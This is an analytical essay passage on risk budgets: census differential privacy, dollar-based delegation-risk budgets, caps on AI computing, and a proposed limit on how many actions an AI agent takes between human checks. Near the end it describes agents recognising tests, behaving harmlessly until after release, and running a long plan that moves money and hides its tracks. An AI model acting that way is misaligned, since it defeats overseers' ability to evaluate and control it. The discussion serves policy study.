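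The committee then divided the budget among levels of geography, and within each level among tables:

| Level | Share of the budget for people | Share of the budget for housing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 3% | 0.5% |
| States | 35% | 0.5% |
| Counties | 11% | 9% |
| Tracts (neighbourhoods) | 17% | 36% |
| Groups of blocks | 31% | 43% |
| Single blocks | 4% | 12% |

Almost a third of the privacy budget for data on people went to one pair of counts for each state: how many residents lived in American Indian and Alaska Native areas, and how many lived elsewhere. Nearly half of the tract-level share went to a table of race by Hispanic origin.

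Abowd and colleagues say that the committee generally set a standard of accuracy and asked for the smallest privacy budget that would meet it. One target was for the largest racial or ethnic group's share of an area's population to be within 5 percentage points of the census count at least 95 percent of the time. The committee therefore based the limit on what users needed rather than on how much harm people should accept, much as Britain bases its carbon budgets on what the economy can manage.

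### What the total leaves out

The 19.61 is partly an artefact of the accounting. The Bureau tracked the budget in a related unit, rho (ρ), which gives tighter totals when there are many releases, and then converted it to ε. It published the sum of the two converted figures to make comparison with earlier trials easier. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* shows that adding the rhos before converting would have given a total of 17.44. The published census statistics and the noise in them would have been the same.

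A higher total budget can come with better protection against a particular threat. Between the April trial and the final version, the budget for people, measured in ρ, more than doubled, but the part for single blocks fell by about four-fifths, which made it harder to find out which block someone lived on. For an outsider who already knows a person's group of blocks and is trying to find the exact block, the handbook gives a limit of 3.06.

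However, the total leaves out some releases. The Bureau published the exact population of each state, because seats in the House of Representatives depend on it, and the exact number of homes on each block. An exact figure counts as an unlimited loss of privacy, so no finite budget could include it. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that their accounting excludes these figures.

Even an ε of 17.44 is very high, since Steinke gives about 1 as a typical value. At 17.44, a result could be about 37 million times as likely with one record as with another, so the limit alone would allow an outsider to become almost certain about someone. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single value of ε gives a very incomplete picture of the protection, and the separate limits for particular threats support that warning. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, called the algorithm's overall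 guarantees poorly understood.

Officials can also add to a budget later. In October 2022 the committee approved additional budget for the next set of tables, after users again asked for greater accuracy. The Census Bureau said its earlier choices for the redistricting data still limited how much it could improve some of the new tables.

Resetting the balance regularly would weaken the limit much more. If a company gives itself a new ε allowance of 1 for its customers' data every midnight, the total reaches 365 after a year by simple addition. A customer's date of birth does not change overnight, so answers from different days combine, and the company has limited only the rate at which the harm accumulates.

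### The dispute over accuracy

The noise mattered more in smaller places. When the Bureau applied the final settings to 2010 data, county populations were off by fewer than two people on average and block populations by about five, which is a large error for a block with three houses. In about 393,000 blocks, the 2020 figures showed people living in households but no occupied homes, because the Bureau had added noise to people and housing separately. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas.

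A larger privacy budget would have improved accuracy only slightly. In an experiment by Abowd and colleagues, increasing ρ by 10 percent reduced errors by roughly 3 percent.

The government abandoned the method in June 2026, when an order by the Secretary of Commerce, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbade adding noise to any new statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. The 2020 figures will stand, and the Census Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

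Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, calls the order politically motivated and expects less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The brewery figures support her prediction of weaker protection, since all five are coarsened totals and together they reveal everything. Her opponents have a point about small blocks, where the noise produced some absurd results. But the Bureau says the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas, so people who need those figures may end up with none. The Bureau also can't keep a running total of privacy loss any more, because the theorems that limit the combined loss apply only to figures with noise.

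### A unit for delegation

Privacy losses add up only because researchers chose to measure them by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. They would not add up if measured by how sure an outsider can become. If an outsider starts out 50 percent sure, ten releases with a privacy loss of 0.1 each could make him up to 73 percent sure, and the next ten up to 88 percent, while the last fifty of a hundred could add less than one percentage point.

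A change of scale would not be enough for delegation. In the voting body of 101 members, the influence that an AI model gains from one more follower depends on how everyone else votes, so a scale that worked for one vote would fail for the next. With differential privacy, the limit on each release holds regardless of what the outsider already knows or what anyone else publishes. Two agencies with data on the same people can therefore add their epsilons without coordinating. Older methods lack this property. If an agency withholds some cells of a table, an outsider who learns one from another source may be able to work out many of the rest.

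A comparable unit for delegation would have to limit how much each handover could reduce human influence. That limit would have to hold whatever else people had handed over or would hand over later, and the limits for individual handovers would have to add up to a limit on the total loss.

Such a ceiling is easy to define, but it would usually be too high to be useful, because the first handover could use up the whole budget. If the other 100 members split evenly, one member's vote decides the outcome, so the ceiling on a single handover is complete control of the outcome. The ceiling for an agency that dismisses its disability assessors has to allow for every other agency having already dismissed its own.

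A statistical agency avoids this problem because it can make the limit on each release as small as it likes by adding more noise. Members of the voting body could try something similar. Suppose ten of them each follow the model's advice with a probability of 55 percent and otherwise vote the opposite way. Each vote then has an ε of about 0.2 with respect to the advice, since $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The ten votes together have an ε of at most about 2, however the other members vote, provided that those members don't see the advice. But each of the ten would vote against the advice 45 percent of the time, even if they thought it was good. The limit would also cover only the model's effect on that vote, not any gradual loss of the members' ability to judge bills for themselves.

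No known measure of delegation provides a useful ceiling of this kind. Counts of a coding agent's decisions or a doctor's AI-assisted colonoscopies show how much someone has delegated, but they don't set an upper limit on the resulting loss, which also depends on who else can still do the work.

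## A proposed budget for delegation risk

An organisation that can't set an upper limit on the harm from each handover could still estimate the average harm and budget for that. The Delegation Risk Framework, a website about managing AI systems and other delegates, proposes measuring risk in dollars and budgeting it like money or computing power. It borrows methods from finance and nuclear safety, and explicitly from carbon budgets.

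According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author, with substantial help from Claude, and the roughly 100,000 words took a few days. The site gives no publication date, though it cites work from 2024. Gooen calls it exploratory writing, warns that some details may be wrong, and describes the numbers as illustrative. Nobody has tested the framework at scale on AI systems. It is still a useful example because it spells out how to set, divide and enforce a budget for delegation.

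### Expected harm in dollars

Gooen defines delegation risk as an expected cost. For each way a delegate could do harm, multiply the probability $p_i$ by the damage $D_i$, then add up the results:

$$\text{Delegation risk} = \sum_i p_i D_i$$

The Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction* gives the simplest example, a Slack bot that answers questions from a company's documents. The part that searches the documents carries a risk of $5 a month, the language model that writes the answers $50, and the part that posts them $1. The total is $56 against a budget of $500, so Gooen advises shipping the bot.

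A longer example in the Delegation Risk Framework breaks down the risk from an AI research assistant with a monthly budget of $2,000:

| Component | What could go wrong | Probability | Damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summarizer | Leaks confidential data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Installs faulty code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
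| Code deployer | Installs malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants too many permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | | $1,770 |

Gooen then adds a checker that catches 99 percent of malicious code, which cuts that line from $100 to $1. The site gives the new total as $671, but the figures add up to $1,671. Faulty code still accounts for $1,000 of that, so a better checker for ordinary bugs would be far more useful. The measure works best for comparisons like this.

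Expected cost leaves out how the losses are spread. Gooen also considers a nuclear plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $10 billion accident, for an expected cost of $10,000 a year. With the total corrected, the research assistant has an expected cost of about $20,000 a year, so it would use up twice as much of a risk budget as the plant. An insurer with thousands of policies might accept that comparison, but people who live next to the plant probably wouldn't.

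The Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* acknowledges that the total is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and that nobody can include a harm they haven't thought of. Rare harms are especially hard to estimate. If the monthly chance of malicious code were 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the original total would be $2,670, well over budget. Five years without an incident would hardly help to show which figure is right, since the chance of that happening is 94 percent at the higher figure and 99 percent at the lower. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* warns that single-number estimates can lead to poor decisions near a critical threshold, such as the limit of a budget.

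### From a total cap to tradable permits

Gooen's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework, proposes setting a risk budget from the top down, as climate policy does for carbon. Policymakers would decide how much total risk from AI is acceptable and divide it among sectors such as healthcare and finance. Each sector would divide its share among organisations, which would divide theirs among individual systems and components. An organisation with spare permits could sell them to one that needed more. Outside auditors would check everyone's figures, and the cap would tighten as safety methods improved.

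The rules for dividing the total are mostly ones that governments have considered for carbon, and they have similar drawbacks. Shares based on current use would favour established AI companies over new ones. The equivalent of equal shares per person would be equal shares per AI system, which a company could easily exploit by splitting one system into ten and claiming ten shares. The framework itself recommends splitting systems into many limited components for safety.

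For a single company, Gooen suggests a cap in dollars per month. Managers would divide it among teams, let the teams trade, report the results every quarter, hire an outside auditor once a year, and lower the cap by 10 percent a year.

Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne has the same effect wherever someone emits it. One dollar of expected harm equals another by definition, but different people may bear the harm. If a bank sells permits to a hospital, total expected harm stays the same, but some of the risk moves from the bank's customers to the hospital's patients.

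Gooen concedes several difficulties. Sensors can measure carbon dioxide, whereas estimating risk from AI takes expert judgment. AI also changes quickly, so a system that was safe last year may be dangerous this year. It is often unclear whether to attribute a risk to the developer, the company that uses the system, the individual user, or whoever supplied the training data. Companies could also move to the country with the most lenient rules.

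Trading would make the measurement problem worse. A company that underestimates its own risk has more permits to sell, and auditors have nothing like a fuel bill to check the estimate against. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, Gooen calls verification "the weakest link" in applying these methods to AI.

### Splitting a total exactly

When a regulator divides a cap among sectors and companies, the parts have to add up to the whole. They do so automatically if the cap is on expected costs. But a regulator might prefer to cap the losses in a bad month, which depend on whether different systems have losses at the same time. To divide that kind of cap, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* recommends a method that banks use to divide a portfolio's risk among its parts.

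Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out the mathematics. If $R$ is the total risk and $x_i$ is the size of component $i$, that component's share is

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

A component's share of the total risk is the rate at which total risk rises as the component grows, multiplied by the component's size. For a smooth measure of risk, the shares always add up to the total if and only if risk scales in proportion to size, so that doubling every component doubles the total risk.

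Suppose a company has two AI systems and measures risk by the standard deviation of monthly losses, which is $300 for the first system and $400 for the second. If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{300^2 + 400^2} = 500$$

The two systems' combined risk is \$500. This is less than the \$700 total of their separate risks because a bad month for one system is often an ordinary month for the other. The Euler shares are $300^2/500 = 180$ and $400^2/500 = 320$, which add up to 500.

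A more obvious method is to measure how much the risk would fall if the company removed each system on its own. Removing the first would cut the risk by $100, to $400, and removing the second would cut it by $200, to $300. Those cuts add up to $300, so $200 of the $500 risk would not be assigned to either system.

The Euler shares change when the two systems' losses become more closely related:

| Correlation between the losses | Total risk | First system's share | Second system's share |
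|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $180 | $320 |
| 0.6 | $628 | $258 | $370 |
| 1 | $700 | $300 | $400 |

The first system's share rises from $180 to $300, although its own losses are no larger or more frequent. Under a national scheme, a hospital could exceed its budget because other hospitals had bought the same software. Tasche notes a related criticism from finance, that the method fits poorly with how large institutions let departments manage their own risks.

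The proportionality condition is a bigger obstacle for delegation. If harm grew with the square of the amount delegated, two components of sizes 3 and 4 would cause $7^2 = 49$ units of harm, but the formula would assign them 42 and 56, which add up to twice the true total. In the voting body of 101 members, the AI model's influence rose steeply with its first followers and then levelled off, so it was not proportional either. Gooen accepts that finding a suitable measure for AI is an unsolved problem. For example, Anthropic's safety levels move in steps, but the formula requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

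### Failures that happen together

Expected costs add up even when failures are linked, so they don't need Euler allocation. Suppose a shop takes orders through two AI systems, one on its website and one on the phone. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing each month, and each failure costs $10,000 in repairs and delays. The expected monthly cost is $100 for each system and $200 for both, whether they fail independently or always together.

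But customers who can't order online can phone instead, unless both systems are down. Suppose a joint failure costs the shop another $500,000 in lost orders:

| | Systems fail independently | Systems always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Website system's own expected cost | $100 | $100 |
| Phone system's own expected cost | $100 | $100 |
| Expected cost of losing both | $50 | $5,000 |
| Total | $250 | $5,200 |

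An auditor who examined each system separately would find $100 in every case. The shop can add joint failure to its list of harms, but then somebody has to decide which system's budget it counts against. The list also gets long, because 50 components form 1,225 pairs, not counting failures of three or more.

The average loss of $5,200 a month can also mislead. If the systems always fail together, the shop loses $520,000 in about one month out of 100 and nothing in the others. Hatmi (2026) makes this point in *The Flattening* about companies whose AI systems share the same errors. Their losses are low in normal quarters and very high in a crisis, so almost no quarter's loss is close to the average.

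Correlation between failures also weakens safeguards. If three checks each catch 90 percent of errors and their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of errors get past all three. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Overview* of such correlations gives a hypothetical example in which shared blind spots let 5 percent through, 50 times the estimate. Three checkers built on the same AI model could easily share blind spots.

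### Why a monthly cap is a rate limit

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* measures delegation risk in dollars per time period. Despite the comparison with carbon budgets, a cap of $500 a month is therefore a rate limit, like the yearly dose limit for radiation workers.

Suppose an office manager answered the questions before the company installed its Slack bot. She knew which documents were out of date and whom to ask when they disagreed. She leaves in the second year, and nobody replaces her. The bot's risk stays at $56 a month, about a ninth of the budget. In the first month the company could have gone back to asking her, but after five years it has nobody to ask, even though it never exceeded its budget.

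A careful analyst would raise the monthly estimate once she had left, because a failure of the bot would do more damage without her as a fallback. The estimate can therefore reflect the loss of a fallback, but only after it has happened.

Expected harm of $56 a month adds up to $3,360 over five years, but most of that total represents accidents that never happened, so it doesn't measure what the company has lost. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in March is still warming the planet in April, whereas a data leak that the bot could have caused in March but didn't makes April no more dangerous. Expected harm therefore fails the condition of persistence, even though we can add it up.

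The yearly tightening does imply a finite total. If a cap of $500 a month falls by 10 percent every year, the amount allowed over all time is

$$6{,}000 + 5{,}400 + 4{,}860 + \dots = \frac{6{,}000}{0.1} = 60{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

This is ten years' worth at the original rate. But it limits only expected accidents, so the company could lose every employee who knows how to do the work without using any more of the budget. Gooen tightens the cap because safety methods should improve, not because past risk has accumulated. A rate limit is the right choice for accidents that leave no lasting damage.

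### Adding slow losses to the list

Gooen could reply that the formula doesn't exclude slow losses. A company can list "nobody here can do this job any more" as a harm and give it a probability and a cost, as it would for any other harm.

Suppose an AI system runs a company's payroll, and each month the supplier has a 0.5 percent chance of withdrawing it. The disruption would cost $10,000 if the company still has payroll staff who can take over, and $400,000 if it doesn't. The expected cost is $50 a month with the staff and $2,000 without them, so letting them go adds $1,950 a month. If training replacements takes three years, the decision commits the company to about $70,000 of extra expected cost, all of which it could charge to the risk budget on the day the staff leave.

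This reply is good and improves on counting handovers. A company could delegate every payslip without incurring the charge, as long as it kept its payroll staff. If it dismissed them, it would have to weigh the charge against the salaries it saved. The budget would then directly cover the loss of the fallback.

The company would need several estimates that are hard to make: how likely the supplier is to withdraw, how much damage that would do, and how long it would take to rebuild the team. The rebuilding time depends partly on how many other companies have dismissed their payroll staff. If the staff stay but gradually lose their skill, the company would also need to estimate how fast skill fades without practice, how fast it returns, and how much more people rely on AI as they get used to it.

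The answer could be sensitive to these quantities. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people improve at tasks they do themselves and lose skill at tasks they delegate. If the share of tasks they delegate stays fixed, their skill settles at a single level. If they delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, they either become fully skilled and stop delegating, or lose the skill and delegate everything.

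For someone who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI, the share of delegated tasks that separates the two outcomes is

$$p^* = \frac{1-a}{1-a+\Delta a}$$

where $a$ is the AI's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ is the strength of skill loss relative to learning. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values of $a = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$, the threshold is one third. Someone who starts by delegating 30 percent of her tasks eventually masters them all, while someone who starts at 36 percent ends up with no skill. If she and the AI both start at 0.8, the threshold is only 11 percent.

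In this model, a slightly larger handover has no long-run effect on a person's skill unless it takes her over the threshold, in which case she loses the skill entirely. To decide how much of the budget a handover should use, a company would have to know how close each employee was to a threshold that moves as AI improves. Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could estimate the quantities from records of repeated tasks, but the values they use are only illustrative.

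Companies can't rely on a drop in output as an early warning either. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models a firm in which AI takes over the tasks that junior staff used to learn from. In the baseline case, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 percent by 2035. But by then it has lost 41 percent of its capacity for work that AI can't do, and the loss reaches 79 percent by 2050. The least certain quantity in the model is how quickly experts' judgment becomes training material as they work through the AI, which no one has measured.

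A manager with a monthly budget also has little reason to look that far ahead. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* summarizes the earlier model that Catrinescu extends. In that earlier model, decision-makers with short horizons delegate too much, and workers bear the long-run losses. A company that counted only its own losses would leave out those of its workers.

Losses to the public are even harder to price. If the last officials who can draft a law without AI retire, a ministry would have to put a dollar value on parliament's lost independence and multiply it by the chance that parliament will need that independence. Nobody has a defensible way to choose either number, so the ministry could meet almost any budget by choosing low ones.

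## Caps on computing power and on unsupervised actions

If a ministry can meet a budget for expected harm by choosing low estimates, a regulator may prefer to cap something that machines already count. Existing proposals cover two such proxies, the computing power that goes into AI systems and the number of actions an AI agent takes before a person steps in.

Developers measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a model takes a huge number of them before anyone uses it. Each answer then takes far fewer, but the total keeps growing as long as people ask questions.

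### Permits modelled on the carbon market

Since 2005, European Union regulators have capped the emissions of companies in the EU carbon market and issued permits that the companies can trade. They issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) proposes a similar market for computing power.

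A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing available for them within a given period. Developers would need permits for these runs and could buy them from one another. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. A careful developer might need 50 permits for 100 units of computing, and a careless one 200. This would reward safety, but the cap would no longer fix the total amount of computing, because 1,000 permits would cover 2,000 units if every developer were careful and 500 if every developer were careless.

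Computing is easy to count because cloud companies already meter and bill for it. But Christoph warns that "compute is not harm" and would use permits alongside safety evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also foresees that developers could avoid permits by splitting a large training run into pieces too small to need them.

The cap applies to a given period, so it is only a rate limit, but people can keep using a model for years after it is trained.

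### A hard limit for each system

Anthony Aguirre would have governments set hard limits on computing power instead of selling permits. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total computation behind any output of an AI model, including training, which would account for most of it. A separate limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second would apply to running the system. Companies would have to report anything above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. Only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, which could contain hardware that confirms their location or disables them when a licence expires.

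Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and his limits would hardly affect everyday delegation. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average chatbot answer takes about $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, and that OpenAI receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 29,000 a second. A single system running at the limit could give

$$\frac{10^{20}}{8 \times 10^{14}} = 125{,}000 \text{ answers a second}$$

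That is more than four times OpenAI's traffic. Models that reason at length use more computing power per answer, so the real margin is smaller. But a country could still delegate a very large number of decisions to AI without reaching the limit.

The European Union's AI Act already counts cumulative training computation for each model. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must meet extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. The threshold triggers scrutiny but does not limit how much computation a provider may use. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such thresholds as one of the best options for identifying potentially high-risk models. Because the Act counts each model separately, a company could train ten models with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each, nine times the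 threshold in total, without crossing it.

### What the same computing buys later

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes almost the same warming whichever year someone emits it, but a unit of computing can do more each year.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's estimate that this price falls by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but less than 5-fold a year two years later.

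Not all of this fall in price comes from needing less computation, since chips also get cheaper and competition cuts profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Among models that offered the best performance for their price, they found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at models that any company can download and run, because competition should leave little room for a markup on them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that the computation needed fell roughly 3-fold a year.

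Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent. Combining these figures gives a rough breakdown of the 13-fold fall:

$$13 \approx 3 \times 1.5 \times 2.9$$

The factor of 3 comes from needing less computation, and the factor of 1.5 from cheaper chips. The remaining factor of 2.9 covers everything else, including competition and differences between the studies. On a logarithmic scale, less computation accounts for a little over two-fifths of the fall.

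Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked what customers buy and found that quality-adjusted prices across the market fell by only about half each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Newer models used up the savings by reasoning at greater length. The cheapest way to do a fixed job can still keep getting cheaper while people choose models that do more. For a cap, that cheapest way matters more, since a company short of permits would look for the smallest model that could do the job.

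If the computation needed for a task falls 3-fold a year, a fixed cap on the computation used to run AI allows nine times as many tasks after two years. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, a fixed cap in dollars would allow 169 times as many.

The timing of use then matters a great deal. Suppose a company has a budget of 300 units of computing, and a task takes one unit in the first year:

| When the company uses its 300 units | Tasks it can hand over |
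|---|---|
| All in the first year | 300 |
| 100 in each of three years | 1,300 |
| All in the third year | 2,700 |

The number of tasks varies ninefold here, whereas warming per tonne varied by about a fifth in the climate model described earlier where timing had the most noticeable effect.

Even a finite lifetime budget might never run out. A company that delegates 1,000 tasks every year would use 1,000 units in the first year, 333 in the second, 111 in the third, and so on, and its total would never exceed 1,500. With a budget of 1,500 units, it could keep delegating at the same rate for as long as efficiency kept improving at that pace.

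Carbon markets usually let companies save unused allowances for later. Bornstein and Bedi would allow the same in their scheme, which gives companies free yearly allowances of electrical power for running AI. They want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete, and saving allowances may do little harm to those aims. But it would weaken a limit on delegation, because an allowance saved for two years would cover at least nine times as many tasks if the computation needed per task kept falling 3-fold a year. Their formula also gives a company more allowances as its use of computing grows, so the total could rise with demand.

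### How far a training cap would have to fall

Christoph and Aguirre are mainly concerned with training, where estimates of the yearly saving differ even more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated how much less training computation a given ability required each year. Their central estimate was 6-fold, but their estimates ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the model family they used for calibration. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates about 20-fold, with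 a range of 2 to 200.

Applied to a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP, these rates give very different results:

| Yearly fall in the training computation needed | What the limit buys after two years, in today's terms | Limit needed by then to keep ability at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 3-fold | $9 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 6-fold | $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
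| 10-fold | $10^{29}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 20-fold | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

If the computation needed for a given ability fell 10-fold each year, a government that wanted to hold ability steady would have to lower the limit within two years to $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would now only require a report. He acknowledges in a footnote that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year, and that a limit would not stay useful for long if this also held for the most capable systems. He would let governments adjust the limit, but they would first have to know how fast the required computation was falling.

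That is difficult, partly because developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the saving comes from better training data, which a cap on computing doesn't limit. And the rate may depend on the size of the model. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better methods may have reduced the computation needed for very small models only about 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware improved over the same period. Gains were much larger at greater scale, and most of them came from two changes in how developers design and train models. A regulator might therefore need a different exchange rate for each size of model.

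A falling limit would also be harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the computing needed for a given training run falls 3-fold each year, a run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would have many more sites to watch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software and tools around a model and on the computing used to run it, so a limit on training could go out of date even if the regulator kept lowering it.

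### Letting agents act for one step longer

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would limit how many actions an AI agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. He worries about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, not a slow loss of influence. But he starts from a similar problem, that a sequence of thousands of actions may be harmful even if each action is harmless by itself.

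His scheme would work like this:

1. The developer lists every action the agent may take by itself, leaving out any that are inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. The developer specifies which actions count towards the limit. Sending a message or making a payment might count, while producing one word of a draft would not.
3. The developer gives the regulator evidence that sequences of up to $T-1$ counted actions carry very low risk, whatever normal situation the agent starts in.
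4. If the regulator accepts the evidence, the agent may take up to $T$ actions in a row. It then has to finish, shut down or consult a person, who carefully supervises what it does next.

The argument uses two levels of risk, low and very low. If 20 actions in a row have proved to be very low risk, then 21 should be at most low risk, because one more action changes little. Once the agent has enough experience with 21, regulators can reclassify 21 as very low risk and allow 22.

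Osogami prefers this to a cap on training because agents get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. He also considers limiting the computation agents use while running, but finds that computation hard to define. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run ends. An agent that keeps learning can turn a long chain of reasoning into a single quick step. Researchers also know less about how ability grows with computation used while running than with computation used in training.

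An agent affects the world through its actions, and it can record them. To judge each action in context, a regulator would need to know the state of the world at the time, and nobody knows which parts of it to watch for early signs of a catastrophe. Counting actions avoids this problem but treats a series of harmless actions, such as bookings, like a series of risky ones. Osogami would partly correct for this by setting separate limits for different types of agent.

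Osogami also notes that length is only the easiest way to compare a new sequence with those already known to be safe, and that a regulator could use more detailed measures of similarity. When agents work together, he would count their joint actions as a connected graph and allow a graph of $N$ actions once all graphs of $N-1$ had proved to carry very low risk. Ten agents that each take five actions on a shared task would together count as taking 50 actions. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. He offers no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

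### When the count starts again

Suppose an agent can take at most 50 actions between human checks, and it takes 1,000 actions a day. Someone has to check it 20 times a day. After 250 working days it has taken 250,000 actions, but never more than 50 without a check. The rule limits how many actions an agent can take before someone checks it, but not how many it takes in total.

Osogami expects careful supervision once an agent reaches its limit, but experienced users already let coding agents run without approvals in many sessions. A company with thousands of checks to do would be tempted to approve each one with a single click. The regulator would have to define how closely a person must be involved, and for how long, before a new sequence of unsupervised actions can begin.

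If the checks were thorough, reviewers' time would indirectly limit the total number of actions. A reviewer who can do 100 careful checks a day could release 5,000 actions a day if $T$ is 50 actions per check, and 100,000 if $T$ is 1,000. This limits the rate of actions, and the limit loosens every time the regulator raises $T$.

Running agents in parallel loosens it too, if nobody has to review them until they reach their limits. A thousand agents with separate tasks could take 50,000 actions before any of them had to stop. In Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Osogami points out that when many copies of an agent work on the same problem, the chance grows that one of them will find a dangerous loophole. He raises this as an objection to limits on running computation, but it also applies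 to his own rule when the copies work independently. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one of a million runs does so is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 63\%$$

### Whether short runs predict long ones

The step from $T-1$ to $T$ is safe only if risk rises gradually with length. Suppose a harmful plan takes at least 100 actions, because the agent has to get access to several accounts, move money between them and hide its tracks. Tests at every length up to 99 would find no disasters and give no warning about length 100. An agent partway through such a plan at action 99 might leave traces, but only someone who knew what to look for would find them.

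Testing every sequence of actions is impossible. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them in about 10 trillion ways in ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 20. Regulators would have to rely on samples. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a disaster, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a disaster in a run is below about $3/n$, so they would need 3 million clean runs to establish a chance below one in a million. If 2 billion agents each completed one run, even a one-in-a-million chance would mean about 2,000 disasters.

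These calculations also assume that agents behave the same way during and after the tests. Osogami warns that an agent might recognize a test, or behave harmlessly until a date after its release. The assumption could also fail without any deception when a new model is introduced, since it might do things in 20 actions that its predecessor could not do in 200.

What counts as one action can also change. An agent that has to send 10,000 messages might write a short program to send them all and run it as a single action. A regulator could refuse to approve such a broad action, or count each message separately. Otherwise, as with computing, the cap would stay the same on paper while people delegated more and more to AI.

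A cautious regulator could respond by raising the limit slowly, as Osogami intends. If each additional action required a month of evidence, raising the limit from 20 to 1,000 would take almost 82 years. Developers would press for larger steps, but evidence from shorter sequences is less informative about larger steps.

### An agency that stays within both caps

The rules in this section might not have stopped the disability agency from dismissing its assessors before testing its AI system. The system could have used a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP and settled each claim in six actions, such as reading the form, requesting medical records and sending the decision. It would then have complied with both the limit on training and an autonomy limit of 50.

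A cap on training could still slow such losses, because less capable AI can take over fewer jobs. But once a model is good enough for a particular job, the cap doesn't limit how many agencies use it or what they give up by using it. Osogami's rule could stop an agent before a bad plan went far, which is valuable, but losses from delegation can also build up over many short, successful runs.

A lifetime total for either proxy would not help the agency's regulator. If the system settled 100,000 claims a year, its total would rise by 600,000 actions a year both before and after the last assessor left. The human checks are more promising. If the law required some claims to go to a person who could decide them without AI, the agency would have to keep people with that skill, however many actions the system took between checks.
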